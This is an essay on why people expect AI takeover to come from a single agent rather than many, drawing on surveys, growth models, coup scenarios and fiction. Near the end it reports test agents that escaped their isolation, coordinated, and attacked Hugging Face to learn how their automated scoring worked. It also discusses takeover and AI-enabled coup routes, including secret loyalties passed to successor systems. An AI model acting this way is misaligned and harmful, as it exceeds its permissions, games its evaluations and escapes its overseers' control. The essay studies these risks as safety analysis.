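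Centralisation of power comes closest to a single-agent takeover, though power could also end up with a few companies or governments. Someone could fear this without imagining an AI that rebels, because the ruler could be human. Some experts on the same panel worried about large numbers of AIs. One imagined 100 or 200 linked agents on three continents, with nobody able to audit them or tell what they were doing.

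A smaller poll from October 2026 does come close to Hanson's scenario. The technology news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a system that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. However, "a system" may mean any system of that kind rather than a single one. A local takeoff also requires the system to leave all its rivals behind, which the question didn't mention. Most of the researchers thought the main dangers would come from how people use AI and from its effects on society.

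### Agents without a number

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in AI and sorted their opinions into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and agreed, for example, that we can always turn it off if it behaves badly. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop its own drives.

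The second cluster's view sounds like the belief that the upstart-vigilance hypothesis is supposed to explain, but Field's statements refer to "AIs" in the plural. He describes people in this cluster as comparing future AI to a species, which has many members. 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, but none of them had to decide whether one such AI would defeat the others.

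Field's results hint that intuition plays some part in beliefs about what AI will want. Of his respondents, 63% said they had never heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument for expecting such drives, or had only heard the name. Since 51% expected the drives, and the two figures add up to 114%, at least 14% must have expected them without knowing much about the argument, at least by that name. They may have worked it out for themselves, picked it up from a film, or attributed human motives to machines, as Pinker suspects. Even that last explanation would only tell us about the motives people expect AI to have, not how many AIs they expect to take control. The percentages are rough, because only about 10% of the people Field invited replied.

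Spoken arguments might reveal more, because speakers choose their own words. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, the models found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The models then grouped the arguments by the mechanism each relied on.

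Twelve speakers described a misaligned superintelligence that eliminates humanity, which was the most common pessimistic scenario. Ten described self-improving AI that escapes human control, and seven feared that AI would concentrate power in a few organisations, a few states or a single system. Only two described networks of AIs that together develop goals nobody understands. At first sight, the speakers worried far more about single machines than about collectives.

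The descriptions of these mechanisms are less clear than their titles. The account of the misaligned superintelligence begins with "AI systems" that pursue their own objectives and ends with "a sufficiently capable misaligned AI" that displaces humanity. Either the guests slipped from many AIs to one, or the language models did when they summarised and combined what the guests had said. Koçak and colleagues wanted to know where optimists and pessimists disagree, and the number of AIs hardly mattered for that purpose.

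The optimists are more informative because a few of them argued that there would be no single winner. Two speakers said powerful AIs would have conflicting interests and would stop one another from dominating. Another expected open-source software and competition to keep rivals close to equal. Yann LeCun argued that breakthroughs spread too quickly through the industry for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. These speakers evidently thought some people expect one AI or company to get far ahead. But most of the optimists gave other reasons for optimism, such as that superintelligence is nowhere near or that designers have no need to give AI a desire for power.

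### What the public says

Pollsters have given the public even less chance to say how many AIs a catastrophe would involve. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The second question is more useful than most because it includes a mechanism, but neither question distinguishes between one AI and many.

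NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI. An evolved alertness to upstarts could explain such widespread concern, but a fear of strangers, a dislike of technology companies or a sober reading of the news could explain it equally well.

Answers to questions like these can also change within an hour. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, at an event that included objections and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports 89 audience members' estimates of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after the event. Among the 15 who already knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average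 rise of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The audience was self-selected, and some people may have felt they ought to give higher answers after the talk. Still, the change suggests that people get many of their beliefs about AI from arguments they have recently heard. This doesn't rule out an evolved disposition, since a speaker's story could persuade people by triggering one. The question Kestin and Soares used was almost the same as Grace's, so nobody knows whether the audience left expecting one AI or many.

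### What language models say

In November 2026, Kauk put the question from Grace's survey to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He also asked each model to choose the most likely cause of the catastrophe from four options: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures, or "rogue AI", meaning loss of control. At their default settings, the models chose rogue AI in 88% of their answers, and 221 of the 241 chose it most of the time. The AI race came second with 10%, and hardly any model chose malicious use.

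None of the four options in Kauk's prompt separates one AI from many, so these results don't show that human writing overwhelmingly presents AI as a single agent seizing control. The prompt describes rogue AI as the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans", and all of its examples are about "AIs". A model would choose this option whether it was trained on stories about one superintelligent machine or on Christiano's story of many AIs turning at once. The option for the AI race includes evolutionary pressures among AIs that eventually displace humanity, which requires several agents. But it also covers armies and companies that hand over control too quickly, and the winner of a race could still be a single AI.

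The near-unanimity also doesn't show how strongly the models favored rogue AI, because each model had to pick one cause. Suppose every model gave rogue AI a 40% chance of being the main cause and each of the other three options 20%. All 241 would then choose rogue AI, even though each gave a 60% chance that the main cause was something else. Carlier and colleagues let people divide their probability among causes and got much more varied results, so we can't conclude from the two studies that models favor rogue AI more than researchers do.

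The 241 models' estimates are also not independent, because developers train the models on overlapping collections of text. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating that text. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appeared in 18% of their explanations. The middle 90% of the models' estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of estimates from the human researchers who had answered the question ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' estimates seem to reflect something like an average of what people have written, without most of the disagreement.

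Language models can still be useful for studying culture. If nearly all of them give the same answer to a question that divides human experts, that answer is probably common in their training text, or developers encouraged it when they adjusted the models' behaviour. If a future study did offer one AI and many AIs as separate answers, and the models overwhelmingly chose one AI, that would be decent evidence that people usually write about AI as a single agent.

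It would not tell us why they do. If an evolved alertness to upstarts makes writers dwell on lone tyrants, a model will learn that pattern from their books. But if writers got the idea from the history of the atomic bomb, or from one another, the books and the model's answers could be the same. The training text also contains serious arguments that one AI would win, and a model may repeat their conclusion because the arguments are common or because they are good. Researchers can test babies, who have not yet read anything, but they cannot test a language model before training, because it cannot yet answer questions.

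## Arguments that one actor could win, and that many would remain

People may expect a single AI to take over because arguments have convinced them that it will. This is the main alternative to the upstart-vigilance hypothesis, and it doesn't require an evolved disposition or a Western habit of crediting individuals. It is most plausible if the arguments could persuade a careful person. They don't have to be correct, since careful people can disagree about a question with so little evidence.

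### Why a small lead might be enough

Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, depends on how the leading project's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project with a six-month lead would finish a week-long transition before any rival began, but it would go through nearly all of a ten-year transition alongside its rivals. On this argument, an unexceptional project could win if it was slightly ahead when the transition started.

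Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI that is good at AI research could improve itself, that the improved version would be even better at research, and so on, leading to a quick local takeoff. Robin Hanson debated this with him on a blog they shared. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson accepts that people would have to prepare early if nobody could predict when this would happen or do much about it afterwards, but he disputes how probable the scenario is.

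### Hanson's reply

Hanson mainly objects that a local takeoff needs too many unlikely things to happen together, which he lists in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* An AI system must find a far faster way to improve itself than any earlier method. The method must work on a very wide range of tasks and keep working through many orders of magnitude of improvement. The system must turn from a tool into an agent, and its goals must change radically as it grows. Its owners must fail to notice, although they have every reason to monitor such a profitable product. Hanson puts the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1%, but most respondents to his Twitter poll named it as their main fear about AI.

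A list like this can make almost anything look improbable, and we can infer little from the number of conditions without knowing how far they depend on one another. If each of the five had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all five would be about 0.24%. But a system that had found a vastly better way to improve itself would probably get better at many tasks, including hiding things from its owners. If the first condition had a 30% chance and each of the others became 80% likely once the earlier ones had been met, the chance of all five would be about 12%.

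Some single-agent takeovers also don't require all five. A dictator who conquers the world with an obedient AI doesn't need the AI to acquire its own goals, so Hanson's estimate covers only some of the takeovers people may have in mind.

His evidence on the first condition is stronger. He asks how *lumpy* innovation is, or how much of it comes in a few big steps. In his conversation with AI Impacts, he pointed out that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations. The best locomotives also improved quite smoothly from about 1800 onwards. He accepted that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was a lump, but thought it no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. *From AGI to ASI* reports a similar pattern in recent AI. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year, mostly through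 many small changes.

In the same conversation, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks much too long. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, says it may come within a decade. Hanson could still be right that progress comes smoothly rather than in large lumps, because smooth progress can also be fast. But he based his long estimate partly on that smoothness, and the inference now looks weak.

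Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind. One candidate is the *reasoning model*, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024. Since then, according to the research institute Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that do not reason. This single idea seems to have sped up progress, but OpenAI did not keep the advantage for long. By March 2025, Google DeepMind had taken the lead with its own reasoning model.

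### How much a lead is worth

Whether half a year is long depends on how fast everyone is growing, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, but *L* years later. Under *exponential growth*, capability multiplies by a constant factor *g* every year, so

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = *g*^*L*.

The formula does not depend on the date, so the ratio between the two projects' capabilities stays the same even as both grow enormously. If capability triples each year, a four-month lead makes the leader 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, times as capable as its rival. If capability grows 30-fold each year, the same lead makes it 3.1 times as capable. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that *effective compute*, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If capability grew at that rate,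 a four-month lead would make the leader about 2.2 times as capable.

Growth is *hyperbolic* when capability also raises the growth rate, as it might if AI took over AI research. The simplest version is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*²,

where *A* is capability and *t* is time. The solution is *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite at the date *T*. If the leader has *τ* years left before its limit, the rival has *τ* + *L* years left, so

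leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = (*τ* + *L*) ÷ *τ*.

A year before the limit, a four-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 16/12, or 1.33, which is less than under slow exponential growth. A month before the limit, the same four-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of five.

| Kind of growth | Value of a 4-month lead | Value of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3 times a year | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
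| Exponential, 10 times a year | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| Exponential, 30 times a year | 3.1 times | 7.3 times |
| Hyperbolic, one year before the limit | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Hyperbolic, one month before the limit | 5 times | 8 times |
| Hyperbolic, one week before the limit | 18 times | 31 times |

In Hanson's description of a local takeoff, the leader outperforms everyone else combined, which is harder than beating the runner-up. With *n* equal rivals, the leader must be more than *n* times as capable as each one. If capability grows exponentially, at tenfold a year, a project would need a lead of more than a year to outperform ten rivals combined. If growth is hyperbolic, any lead is eventually enough, because the leader passes this threshold once *τ*, the time left before the limit, is less than *L*/(*n* − 1), where *L* is the lead. A project four months ahead of ten equal rivals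 would begin to outperform them combined about 13 days before the limit.

Someone who expects growth of this kind, and thinks rivals cannot catch up, has a straightforward reason to expect a single winner, while someone who expects steady exponential growth should be much more doubtful. They disagree about the shape of the growth curve, and neither position requires any feelings about upstarts.

### What the model leaves out

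Nothing in the physical world becomes infinite, so hyperbolic growth has to stop somewhere. *From AGI to ASI* notes that in natural systems, frictions usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before the limit, and that nobody knows where this would happen for AI. If growth slowed a year before the theoretical limit, a four-month lead might never amount to much more than a 1.33-fold advantage. Once the leader reached a plateau, its rivals would catch up, unless it had already used its advantage against them.

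The model also represents capability as a single quantity that grows with computing power. If each further gain in capability takes many times more computing power than the last, exponential growth in computing power produces only steady growth in capability, and a rival with half the computing power may be only slightly less capable.

The projects in the model also don't affect one another. In practice, rivals hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and study one another's products, which would shorten the lag. A leader might lengthen it by keeping its methods secret or sabotaging its competitors. We can't determine from the model which effect would be larger, and this may matter more than the difference between tripling and growing tenfold.

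Finally, an actor can be more capable than its rivals without controlling them. A project that does research five times as fast as its rivals does not necessarily have five times as many soldiers or power stations. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not conquer the world. Defenders of the single-winner argument can reply that a superintelligent AI would find better ways to use a monopoly, or would have fewer scruples about using it. That may be true, but it is a further claim about the AI's abilities and aims that doesn't follow from the size of the lead.

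### What the record shows so far

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 tests. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

Some of the 17 changes of leader were between models from the same company. GPT-5, for example, took the lead from one OpenAI model and lost it to another. Epoch AI also counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, even by less than the margin of error, so several companies may have been level for much of the period.

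*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the four-month figure is rough. Chinese models have been further behind. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

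In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong writes that if the top model's lead over the rest on the index really has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a "winner-take-all" business. But a percentage lead is hard to interpret unless a score of zero means no ability at all, because adding 100 points to every score would shrink the lead without changing any model. DeLong is also writing about which companies will make money, and an industry's profits can be low until one firm makes a breakthrough.

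The record is evidence against the idea that some project had already pulled away by mid-2026. GPT-4 led for a year, and other companies still overtook it. But these leads come from a period when the best score on the index rose in a roughly straight line, so we can't infer from them how much the same lag would matter during an explosion. In the hyperbolic model, even a seven-week lead makes the leader eight times as capable as its rival when one week remains. The index also dates models by their release, so it doesn't capture any lead a company may have with an unreleased system.

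### Why there might be many systems

*From AGI to ASI* treats large groups of AI agents as one of several routes to superintelligence. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that such groups deserve much more attention. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that this ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone.

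In one example, a group of AI agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs the analysis. The first agent then writes the report. With enough agents and a common way for them to communicate, a network might come to handle every kind of work, either gradually or suddenly when somebody adds a better coordinator. People might not notice, because the tests developers use are designed for single systems.

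Their economic argument is that a top model costs too much for most jobs. A business that wants to sort its invoices will buy a cheaper system that does the job well enough, so demand should support a great variety of specialised systems.

This argument is convincing for work such as processing invoices. It is weaker when someone is trying to beat an opponent, because a slightly worse system may then be worth very little. *From AGI to ASI* mentions this exception, giving cyber defence as an example. A struggle for control of the world would be an extreme case. A market with thousands of cheap specialist systems could exist alongside one project whose best system no rival can match.

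*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, makes a different case, based on the history of intelligence. Earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger, language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing let people run institutions that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy. If AI continues the pattern, the next leap should come from billions of people and AI agents working together.

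They also claim that a single model can reason like a group. On hard problems, some reasoning models produce something like a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. Developers had rewarded these models only for accurate answers. In experiments, amplifying the debate made the answers more accurate.

The findings about reasoning may well be right, but they are weak evidence about who would hold power. A debate inside one model takes place in a system that one company owns. Human institutions are social too, yet the despotic kingdoms Boehm describes depended on thousands of people cooperating under one ruler. Evans and his co-authors seem to recognise the problem, since they want governments to build AI systems that check those of private companies and of other branches of government. These checks would be unnecessary if a society of many minds automatically kept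 power divided.

Both papers therefore give reason to think there will probably be many AI systems. This would lead to a multipolar outcome only if the systems served different actors or pursued different aims.

### One person with a loyal workforce

The single winner could also be a human. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

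The argument starts from a ruler's need for supporters, which made Boehm's upstarts easy to defeat. A ruler needs soldiers to follow his orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that could do all this work might obey only him. The sanctions that foraging bands use against a bully would achieve little against a ruler who did not need other people's help.

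Forethought describes several ways this could happen. During a military crisis, a government might hurry to deploy robot soldiers without settling whether they should obey the law or the president when the two conflict. The head of an AI company might secretly tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, some of which would eventually run military equipment. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. They might not need to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

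This danger exists even if several companies are equally capable, because one president could use their products to take over the state. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher, though, if there is only one leading project. The danger also exists if the AI systems have no goals of their own. If they do have hidden goals, the plotters might take power and then lose it to the systems.

A coup in one country is not enough for a single-agent takeover. Forethought suggests that very rapid progress might make the leading country so dominant that its new ruler could control the rest of the world. This step again depends on the growth model. If a dictator took over the United States while Chinese AI was seven months behind, there would still be two great powers unless growth was fast enough to make a seven-month lead decisive.

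Forethought also thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, outside experts could check systems for secret loyalties, and laws could prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. These measures would divide control, much as bodyguards with mixed loyalties would restrain a king.

An evolved alertness to upstarts would fit this route to a single winner better than any other, because it involves an ambitious human and followers who cannot desert him. Someone with that disposition might find the argument especially gripping. But the argument rests on how coups work and what AI might be able to do, and someone without that disposition could check each step and reach the same conclusion.

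### When many copies count as one

It is sometimes hard to count the agents, as with copies of one system. Models of a single rational agent assume one set of goals, so the question doesn't arise in them. For copies of a real system, we would have to find out whether they act together.

Human plotters have to find one another, build trust and keep the plan secret, and a single defector can ruin it. Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents would have several advantages. Copies of one model are less likely to have different goals, agents can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator could deal directly with every member instead of relying on layers of managers. But a million copies working for a million customers would have different instructions and information, so they might not take the same side despite their shared origin.

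An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how OpenAI's automated scoring worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

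In some ways the agents behaved as a unit. More than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, so the ratio of 700 to 1,200 probably understates how united they were. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent organised much of the earlier work and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. The agents who received them often passed parts on.

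In other ways, the agents behaved like separate actors. They came from more than one model, so a common origin cannot fully explain their cooperation. They developed rules for vetoing or pausing one another's work, and sometimes stopped cooperating and came into conflict. One agent refused to take part. David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, called them a "complex mini-society", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

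The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part in the attack to analyze them. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. The agents that found the message board were also mostly looking for a way to cheat, and the many thousands that never found it might have behaved differently.

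The incident suggests that neither way of counting is quite right. Hundreds of agents pursued a common aim without being identical, and without anyone having built a single superintelligent system. For people trying to stop such a group, knowing whether its members would restrain one another is more useful than counting them. These agents mostly did not, but they had a temporary reason to cooperate because many of them faced the same kind of impossible task. The attack declined within about a day of its peak, after many of the agents' runs had ended and the stolen access had revealed little about the scoring. A group trying to govern the world would have to stay united for much longer, and through disputes over much more than a test score.

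## Stories, models and institutions that also favour a single agent

People can expect a single AI to take over even if they have no evolved wariness of upstarts and have never heard a good argument for local takeoff. They may have picked up the idea from films, or from how researchers model AI and companies sell it.

### Good stories and likely futures

Bostrom (2002) suggested in *Existential Risks* that fiction distorts people's sense of what is realistic, because much of what they hear about the future comes from it. Some scenarios recur because they make good stories, and people mistake their familiarity for probability. Bostrom called this *good-story bias*. His example is humanity suddenly dying out, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Hardly anyone makes films about this because it would be no fun to watch, though he thinks it may be much more probable than heroes fighting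 off an army of robots.

His remedy is to give more credence to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones. The slow erosion that Beren describes is boring, since it has no villain and no decisive battle. A machine that decides to rule the world makes a better story because it gives the writer a character with a goal and the hero someone to fight. Good-story bias could therefore make people overestimate the likelihood of a takeover and underestimate that of slow erosion.

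Bostrom offered the bias as a supposition and cited no experiment that tests it. The research he cited was mostly about risks to oneself, such as the finding that about three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver. He called the evidence on such biases ambiguous and warned against applying it to human extinction.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* describes how fiction could mislead people who know that it is fiction. He writes that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People did not believe the films were true, but they treated them like historical cases and asked whether the same events would happen again.

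Yudkowsky thinks stories distort forecasts before anyone weighs the evidence, by influencing which possibility people consider first. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. If a film makes 20 independent guesses about the future, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is less than one in a million. Someone who starts by asking whether the film will come true has singled out one possibility among a million for no good reason, and even answering "probably not" greatly overstates its chance.

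He admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, someone pointed out that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had one and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional person.

### Whether stories favour one machine

Not all of the stories Yudkowsky mentions feature a single AI. HAL, in *2001*, is one computer, but it runs only a spaceship. *The Terminator* has one ruling system with an army of robots. Asimov wrote about many robots, and the Borg in *Star Trek* are a collective. Yudkowsky complains that *The Matrix* brings to mind "marching robot armies defeating humans after a long struggle", when he wants people to consider a superintelligence that wins at once.

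A local takeoff, like sudden extinction, makes a poor film because it could be over before the hero learns of any danger. Good-story bias should therefore lead people to expect a long war that humans might win. This bias may help explain why the public imagines domineering machines, but it doesn't explain well why Bostrom and Yudkowsky took local takeoff seriously, since both warned readers not to trust films.

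If fiction is the cause, people's expectations should follow what they have watched, so a generation that grew up with films about swarms should expect swarms. People should also overestimate the chance of dramatic events that involve no bid for power, such as a first meeting with friendly aliens. The upstart-vigilance hypothesis predicts neither pattern. A correlation between watching science fiction and expecting a takeover would still be weak evidence that fiction is the cause, because people who already find the idea gripping may choose those films.

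Fiction is also not a fully independent explanation. In many films, a tyrant threatens a small group of people, who overcome their fear and unite to bring him down, much as Boehm's foragers do to an upstart. If audiences enjoy this plot because they have inherited an alertness to upstarts, then films may be how that alertness reaches their beliefs about AI. A researcher who compared only people with the same viewing habits would miss this part of the alertness's effect. But writers also have practical reasons to prefer a single villain, who is much easier to film than a market because one actor can play him and the hero can defeat him at the end.

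### The Sable scenario

Yudkowsky has since written fiction about AI himself. The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, is a story about one AI that destroys humanity. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts that Sable explores many ways to gain power, then designs and releases a disease that spreads easily and seems mild.

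Yudkowsky and Soares write in the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that their scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go in many other ways. They explain that each choice they made may seem plausible, but the whole path becomes improbable after only a few choices. Ten choices that each had a 70% chance of being right would give the story about a 3% chance. They still think the ending is easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to it.

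If many routes lead to extinction, some could involve several AIs, so a reader who finishes Yudkowsky and Soares's book expecting a single AI to cause it has mistaken an illustration for the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares say they tell a story because stories can be compelling "in ways that dry reason cannot". But in 2007 Yudkowsky argued that stories influence even people who don't believe them. If he was right, a disclaimer may not do much to prevent that mistake.

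Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is fiction. They question whether the book proves its case, and they are not neutral, since Mechanize is an AI company. But if they are right about how much of the book is fiction, many readers will probably remember Sable better than the reasoning.

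Retelling may strengthen the effect. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the 40-minute video version simplified or cut several plot points to save time. A story about one machine loses little from such cuts. If the book had described 40 AIs with shifting alliances, the alliances would probably have been cut first. Stories about a single agent could therefore spread more easily even if their original writers had no preference for a single agent.

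### Why theorists start with one agent

Researchers who ignore fiction may still end up with a single AI because one agent is easier to model. In the standard model, a *rational agent* gives each possible outcome a number, called its *utility*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × utility of the outcome).

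With one agent, the formula determines the choice. With two, each agent's best action depends on what the other will do, so the theorist has to solve a game, which may have several solutions. Ten agents could form 1,013 alliances of two or more. A researcher who wants a clear result therefore has good reason to start with one agent. This does no harm unless someone then treats that assumption as evidence of how many powerful AIs there will be.

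Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that this model is anthropomorphic even though it mentions nothing human. Theorists began with an idealised human decision-maker and removed the human values and limitations, but kept the mind's role in guiding decisions. This left what he calls a "mind-shaped slot" for AI to fill. People then tend to assume that an advanced AI will, like an animal, exist continuously as an individual, learn from its own experience and pursue goals in the world. Software need not do any of this. A company can start a program for a task and stop it afterwards, and it can transfer what one system has learned by copying a file.

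His alternative is *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a text or predicting whether people would approve of a plan. Together they could do anything a general intelligence could, including developing new services. AI could then speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Growth could still be explosive, but it would be spread across many systems.

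Drexler also disputes an assumption he found widespread in informal discussions of AI safety, that a system of rational AIs will behave like one agent. A standard voting paradox shows why it need not. Suppose three AIs choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each AI is consistent, but the group's preferences are circular, so no utility function can describe them. One of Drexler's own objections is that there is no standard way to combine different agents' utilities. He adds that an outsider can ask one AI to criticise another's proposal, an option that a single-agent model leaves out.

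Anthropomorphism can't by itself explain why people expect one ruler, and neither can the picture of AIs as alpha males. Someone who imagined AIs as people should expect many of them. The preference for one agent must come from the wish for a simple model, or from the habit of treating a whole system as an agent. A model with human origins can still be accurate. Drexler accepts that people could combine AI services into a dangerous agent, and that one could emerge without anyone intending it.

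If modelling habits are the cause, the expectation of a single ruler should be strongest among people trained in decision theory and weaker among engineers who build systems out of parts. It should also be just as strong for kind AIs as for cruel ones, because the equations are the same whatever the agent's goals. If vigilance toward upstarts is the cause instead, people should be quicker to expect a single ruler when they imagine the AI as hostile.

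Language models have weakened part of this case. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. After the release of GPT-4, he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still thought his overall picture had held up well, partly because developers adapt general models to narrow jobs. He also pointed out that a model without goals of its own can play an AI that plans to conquer the world if someone prompts it to. The same model could therefore act as a harmless translator and a would-be conqueror at once. He attributed research groups' continued desire to build one powerful agent to institutional inertia and bragging rights, among other things.

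### One product at a time

The philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo describe these institutional pressures in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. AI companies release their work as a series of named models. They also have a technical reason to concentrate on one model at a time. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, by which a model's performance improves predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, so a company with money to spend can get a fairly reliable return by making one model bigger.

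Benchmarks then rank these models individually. A well-known example tests each model in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The company at the top of a ranking gets press coverage, investment and recruits, so it has a much stronger incentive to build the next top model than to build a team of different ones. Singer and Garzino Demo think most research on aligning AI also focuses on a single agent, because it models the problem as an interaction between humans and one other player.

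They attribute all this to incentives and infrastructure and offer no psychological explanation. They are also writing about scientific discovery, not takeover, and want developers to build diverse teams of AIs because they expect such teams to make more breakthroughs.

The way companies present their products may also affect how many AIs people think they are dealing with. Most leading models are *mixtures of experts*, in which a router sends each query to particular parts of the system, but users see only one name and one voice. Users who think of such a model as a single AI are roughly right, since developers train the experts together and, as Singer and Garzino Demo point out, the experts share the same blind spots. But a company could also put one name on a group of very different models, and most users would never know. Since people seem to generalise from one assistant to AI as a whole,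 a single name may lead them to imagine a single AI in charge.

Singer and Garzino Demo rely on examples and do not count how often researchers assume one AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched more systematically, reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk. They found that the papers generally treat AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep rising, and that almost none discuss the money, chips or politics that AI development depends on. They also describe a long habit of staging contests between human and machine, from chess to a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Because these contests have only two sides, they present AI as a single opponent.

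Bareis and colleagues, however, criticise researchers for separating AI from society, which a paper could do while still describing many AIs. They do not report how many papers assumed a single AI, and they left out the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place.

Rankings may not teach people to expect a permanent winner either, because the model at the top changes so often.

If institutions are why people expect a single agent, that expectation should shift toward groups within a few years if companies start selling AI mainly as teams of agents. An evolved disposition would change far more slowly. People should also picture a single AI when they imagine something good, such as a cure for cancer, because they are thinking of the same products.

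### The founders' default

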